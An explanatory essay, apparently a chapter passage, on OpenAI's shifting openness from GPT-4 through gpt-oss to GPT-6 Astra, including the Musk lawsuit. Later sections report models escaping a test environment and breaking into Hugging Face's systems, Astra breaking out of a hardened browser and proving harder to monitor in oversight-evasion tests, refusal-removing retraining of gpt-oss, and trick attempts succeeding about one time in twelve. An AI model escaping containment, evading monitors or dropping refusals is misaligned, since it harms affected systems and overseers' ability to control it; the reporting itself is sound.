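| Training method | Main settings published | General outline only |

Much of the report describes how GPT-4 behaves. Willison found the appendices particularly interesting, including examples of harmful answers before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by publishing test scores, safety findings and plain statements of the model's limits together.

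To interpret a model's scores, readers need to know something about how it was built. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, welcomed the use of human exams but said it was hard to judge how impressive the results were without the technical details. For example, if the training data included similar questions, a high score is weaker evidence that the model can reason about new ones. Outsiders who can't see the data have to rely on the company's own checks.

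### The critics and Sutskever's answer

Wolf was blunter about the decision itself, telling MIT Technology Review in *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI was now "a fully closed company with scientific communication akin to press releases for products". Ben Schmidt, of the AI company Nomic, tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI".

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, which The Verge published the next day, Schmidt told Vincent he objected because people need to know what is in the training data to work out where a model will fail. He said that, similarly, he would not trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a business was entitled to keep its methods private but called doing so a "bad precedent". He asked how outside researchers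 were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that nearly all of OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became able to cause great harm. He also told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that competition was the more important reason. The 2018 Charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons to publish less.

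When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful, and predicted that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models two years later.

His admission doesn't match his 2016 email, which argued for sharing less as AI came closer. By that account, OpenAI had reached the stage at which he expected it to close by 2023, rather than made a mistake. He also answered a question about sharing research by talking about open-sourcing, although OpenAI had already published its GPT-3 research while keeping the model's weights private.

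Some people suspected that OpenAI had another motive, to avoid lawsuits. Companies that train models on text from the web may use copyrighted work, and a list of sources could help someone sue them. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not respond when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material. That does not prove the data included any, but outsiders could not check.

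None of these three articles quotes Brockman on the missing details, so they don't show whether he shared Sutskever's reasons. In September 2026, when Stratechery asked about the size and design of a later model, Brockman said "we're not talking about the internal details" and gave no reason.

### Brockman's case for gradual release

Brockman did explain why OpenAI put its models into use. After his TED talk in April 2023, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him why there wasn't a huge risk of something terrible emerging from the technology. Brockman replied that these were questions of "degree and scale and timing", according to The Hammock Papers (2025), which reproduces the exchange. He said people overlook that the way a technology becomes part of the world is also hard to predict, which is one reason it is "so important to deploy incrementally". He also stressed giving the models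 high-quality feedback. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A great talk for AI noobs according to an AI noob*, compares his view to raising a child, where steady correction works better than a plan made in advance.

In 2019 Brockman had argued for defaulting to caution when people disagreed about a release. That caution is easier to reconcile with the willingness to experiment if it applies to releasing weights, while the experiments involve a service that the company can restrict or switch off. Switching off the service may still not undo the model's effects on its users.

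OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 partly followed this policy. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the model finished training "in August or so" of 2022, and that OpenAI then waited six months before launching it. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. The time from August to the mid-March launch is closer to seven months, and *GPT 4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, quotes OpenAI's paper as giving eight months of safety work before launch. The figures may be measured from different starting points.

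Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. OpenAI trained the model to give the kind of answers that people rated highly. It reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. This is evidence that the delay made the model somewhat safer, though OpenAI chose the test.

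Brockman gave a more practical reason for launching ChatGPT first. He wanted OpenAI to have tested the servers and software for running such models before GPT-4 arrived, and he did not expect people to love GPT-3.5. Some people were already using a version of GPT-4 before its launch, as part of a gradual release they had not been told about. They had been using Microsoft's Bing chatbot since February, and Microsoft confirmed that it ran on GPT-4 the day the model launched.

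The argument for gradual release supports letting the public use a model early while OpenAI watches what happens and corrects it, but it does not by itself support withholding the technical details. Users could have tried GPT-4 and reported its failures just as well if OpenAI had published the number of parameters. If Schmidt is right, knowing what was in the training data would have made their feedback better. Sutskever conceded that "if more people would study those models, we would learn more about them", and OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason.

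Anyone defending the secrecy on these grounds would also have to assume that technical details help rivals catch up, and that close rivals push everyone to release sooner. If so, secrecy would allow more time between one step and the next. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that he would like companies to agree on a process for slower releases of models with unprecedented capabilities. But companies were already competing to release models. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic announced its Claude model and Google said it would open its PaLM model to outside developers.

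The premise about speed would also justify a narrower policy, in which OpenAI kept details from competitors but showed them in confidence to independent examiners. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for saying less but worried about power concentrating in a few companies. She told Vincent that individual firms should not make such decisions alone and that independent third parties should have a larger role in examining the risks.

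Gradual release and secrecy both helped OpenAI commercially. Lowe said that OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine GPT-4, and Kahn pointed out that rivals without such a popular product would find this hard to match. Brockman presented this feedback at TED as a way to make AI safer, but it also helped OpenAI stay ahead of its rivals, as did keeping GPT-4's design and data private.

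## Open weights again: gpt-oss in 2025 and Brockman's position in 2026

After GPT-2, OpenAI released no language model weights for almost six years, while other companies released many. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). R1 shook the industry because it reasoned well at a much lower cost, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). Many other Chinese open models followed.

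That same month, someone on Reddit asked Altman about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and added, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". In the full answer, which Willison reproduces, Altman qualified this by saying that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. He did not say who disagreed, so we can't infer Brockman's position from the remark.

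Altman had considered giving away a model well before DeepSeek's success. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release one with roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quotes it. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Investors have little reason to back a start-up whose product OpenAI gives away. GPT-4 had finished training by then, so OpenAI would have kept its best model and given away an ability it had reached two years earlier. It never released the model Altman described, but what it did in 2025 was similar.

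On 31 March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, quoted in Willison (2025), explained that start-ups and developers wanted to train models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. A model that runs on OpenAI's servers can't meet all of these needs.

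### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and a router selects the four highest-scoring ones for each token. The larger model therefore uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters per token, which reduces the computation needed to run it, although the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. OpenAI also stored most of the weights at just over four bits each. The larger model takes up less than a fifth of the space GPT-3 does.

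| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Size of the weights | About 65 GB | About 14 GB |
| Hardware needed | One graphics chip with 80 GB of memory | A device with 16 GB of memory |
| Closed OpenAI model with similar scores | o4-mini | o3-mini |

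The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that the larger one matched or beat o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model from that April, on tests of competition coding, general problem solving and tool use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical document published the same day, makes the more modest claim that the larger model "approaches" o4-mini.

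The models were strongest in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students, the larger model got 92.5 per cent of the answers right without any tools. It was weaker in some languages, scoring 86 per cent in Spanish but 62 per cent in Yoruba on a translated general-knowledge test. OpenAI's best closed reasoning model of the time, o3, scored 78 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI had said that open models would help emerging markets, but this one would be much less useful to a Yoruba speaker than to a Spanish speaker.

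Goldman noted that OpenAI published no comparison with Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's or Qwen. OpenAI told reporters it would leave such comparisons to others. Two days after the release, it launched GPT-5, so its best model was again closed.

OpenAI disclosed far more about gpt-oss than about GPT-4. The model card gives the number of layers, design details and the computing power used, which was 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the larger model. It also describes the routing mechanism in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce, although Goldman reported that OpenAI had left it out. OpenAI withheld the training data and most of the training method. It described the data only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It had been more open about the data for GPT-3, naming the five sources and their shares in 2020, even though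 it did not release that model's weights.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought OpenAI had done this on purpose. He pointed out before the release that the design used only publicly known components, so OpenAI could offer something useful without exposing what made its best models good. He seems right about the design, but OpenAI also said it had trained the models with techniques informed by o3 and other internal systems, and nobody can recover those techniques from the weights.

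### Testing a release that nobody can recall

OpenAI can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. An attacker would use an altered version, so testing the model as released is not enough.

OpenAI tried to simulate an attacker by training two versions of gpt-oss-120b that would not refuse requests, one on specialised biology data and the other on cybersecurity data. It tested whether either reached "High", the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that neither did. Three outside groups of experts had reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions.

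The company also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with open models. It found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model with no special training scored close to the deliberately altered version of gpt-oss.

These were much better grounds for a decision than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2. Using its own training system also made the test harder to pass, since few attackers have anything as good. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself, and "High" concerns severe harm, so a model could stay below it and still be useful for fraud. Attackers may also find better ways to retrain the model later, when it will still be available. Comparing each release only with existing open models can also miss a large combined increase in risk if developers keep releasing models slightly more capable than the last, even though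 each can truthfully say that its own model added little.

Publishing the weights also let outsiders look for problems. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety flaws. It said it had not directly trained the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer, because such training could teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Researchers could use the chain of thought to build their own monitoring systems.

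### Brockman's explanation and the critics

Brockman told reporters at a briefing that "it's been a long time" since OpenAI had released an open model. He called open models "complementary to the other products that we release", and said that together they would speed up the company's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) quotes him calling the release "really incredible".

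Brockman and OpenAI both used the word "complementary". In March OpenAI had told the White House that the choice between open and closed AI was a false one and that the two could work "in a complementary way", a passage it quoted in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). Brockman and Altman are both on the release's long list of contributors, without a description of what either of them did.

The word is a fair description of the business. The free models suited customers who could not send their data to OpenAI, and OpenAI directed anyone who wanted image features or built-in tools to its paid service. OpenAI also hoped that governments would build on American models instead of what it called "autocratic AI". Goldman thought the release was clearly a response to open-source competition, and Altman's 2022 email makes it plausible that OpenAI also saw a commercial advantage in giving a model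 away.

The retraining test comes closer than any of this to answering Brockman's 2020 objection that open source has no undo button. If OpenAI releases only models that it thinks are too weak to cause severe harm even in the wrong hands, it should rarely need to undo a release. This rule is coherent, and it would also explain why OpenAI keeps the weights of its most capable models private.

Goldman reported that experts considered the new models "hardly 'open'", mainly because of what open source means. OpenAI did not release the training data and full methods, so gpt-oss is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. OpenAI mostly used the correct term, open-weight, though "oss" usually stands for open-source software, and OpenAI called GPT-2 "open source" in its policy post.

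Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, was more sympathetic. He told Goldman that Meta and the French company Mistral also kept proprietary information out of their open releases, and that OpenAI had done the best it could while protecting its business. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. OpenAI was therefore following common practice when it withheld such information, though a Swiss public consortium has released a model's weights, data and training code.

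### No clear successor by December 2026

OpenAI appears not to have released another general-purpose open-weight language model since. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes the closed GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no such model. The evidence for the months before July is thinner. In 2026, a user in the forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models* was still asking for a new gpt-oss, and suggested training it on the outputs of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's August 2026 speed tests of its Jalapeño chip, published in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, used the year-old gpt-oss-120b.

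Altman had said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, is one measure of which models developers used. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, so at most one could have been OpenAI's. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but it serves the kind of developer that gpt-oss was meant for.

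### The open-source claim in court

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer Steven Molo told the jury on 14 May 2026 that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the company's technology, as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). This was part of Musk's broader claim that they had breached a charitable trust created by his $38 million in donations. He wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and both men removed from their posts.

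Molo's reading of the founding certificate was generous to his client, since the certificate says only that OpenAI "will seek to" open-source technology "when applicable". Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that there was no evidence of any restrictions on Musk's donations. She also asked why he had set up his own AI company as a for-profit if he believed AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, KTVU reported. That is a good question about Musk's sincerity, but his conduct at another company isn't evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

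The jury did not have to choose between these accounts, because on 18 May, after about two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to Capital Brief, jurors found that Musk had known by 2021 about the conduct he was suing over, but he did not sue until 2024, after a three-year limit had passed. He had noticed the change by then, since he had complained about Microsoft's GPT-3 licence in 2020.

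The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that jurors had answered only the questions about time limits. The court therefore never ruled on what "open source" or "when applicable" required of OpenAI. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even if he wins, the judges might reopen only the question of timing.

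### Who could use GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision about access in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

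OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. On 3 September it opened the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work further, allowing it first for a small group of testers and planning to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

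OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by model size, and everyone who downloaded a given version got the same model. Astra, however, treated customers differently, refusing more requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky, and automated monitors could stop a task midway. These controls work only while the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so OpenAI added monitoring.

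OpenAI admitted that it expected the limits to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that they would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. General access widened quickly, though. By 17 November, OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to subscribers and through the API at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

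### Brockman on access in 2026

Brockman was the public face of the Astra launch. "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority," he told reporters, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Sutskever had expected in 2023 that safety would become a stronger reason for secrecy, but Brockman's statement was about priorities in general, and he did not use it to explain why OpenAI kept Astra's design private.

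He argued for access in an interview with Stratechery recorded before the launch. He said it was "actually very important" that this capability was "not being locked up forever in a small number of labs", because OpenAI's mission included distributing power broadly. He expected attackers to get similar abilities eventually, but only after a "Defender's Window" in which defenders could use the best models first and repair their systems. OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company and had used Astra to look for weaknesses.

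This is a better argument for delay than his 2019 comparison of GPT-2 with a security flaw. Software companies can patch the flaws Astra finds, so a head start for defenders has a clear purpose. But the head start helps only those who get access and act on it, and Brockman did not say how long it should last.

He also thought too much restriction had done harm. He said that when capable hacking models appeared, there was an instinct to "restrict access massively", and since the field kept moving, "there's time that defenders lost". He had just mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model, so he may have been criticising a rival's caution as well as his own company's.

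This is less persuasive as an answer to the question he was asked. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the gpt-oss weights. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not tested its own defences earlier. Limits on outside access can't explain that, because OpenAI always had full access to its own models. Brockman conceded that access was only part of the problem and that a company's effort also matters. He added that the weaker models available a few months before would have achieved much less.

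Brockman wanted to distribute power by giving people access to Astra, but he did not propose releasing its weights. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own machines can keep doing so whatever OpenAI decides. If it relies on Astra instead, OpenAI can change the price, stop a task or close the account. Brockman's position therefore spreads the use of powerful AI much more widely than control over it. There are good reasons for OpenAI to keep control of a model that can break into well-protected systems, but doing so means accepting some concentration of power.

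OpenAI also said less about how it had made Astra than about how it had made gpt-oss. Brockman would not discuss the design, but said OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips. People outside the company were then debating whether its training methods had made Astra harder for humans to monitor. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Researchers can download gpt-oss and examine its reasoning themselves, but they depended largely on OpenAI to learn why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.
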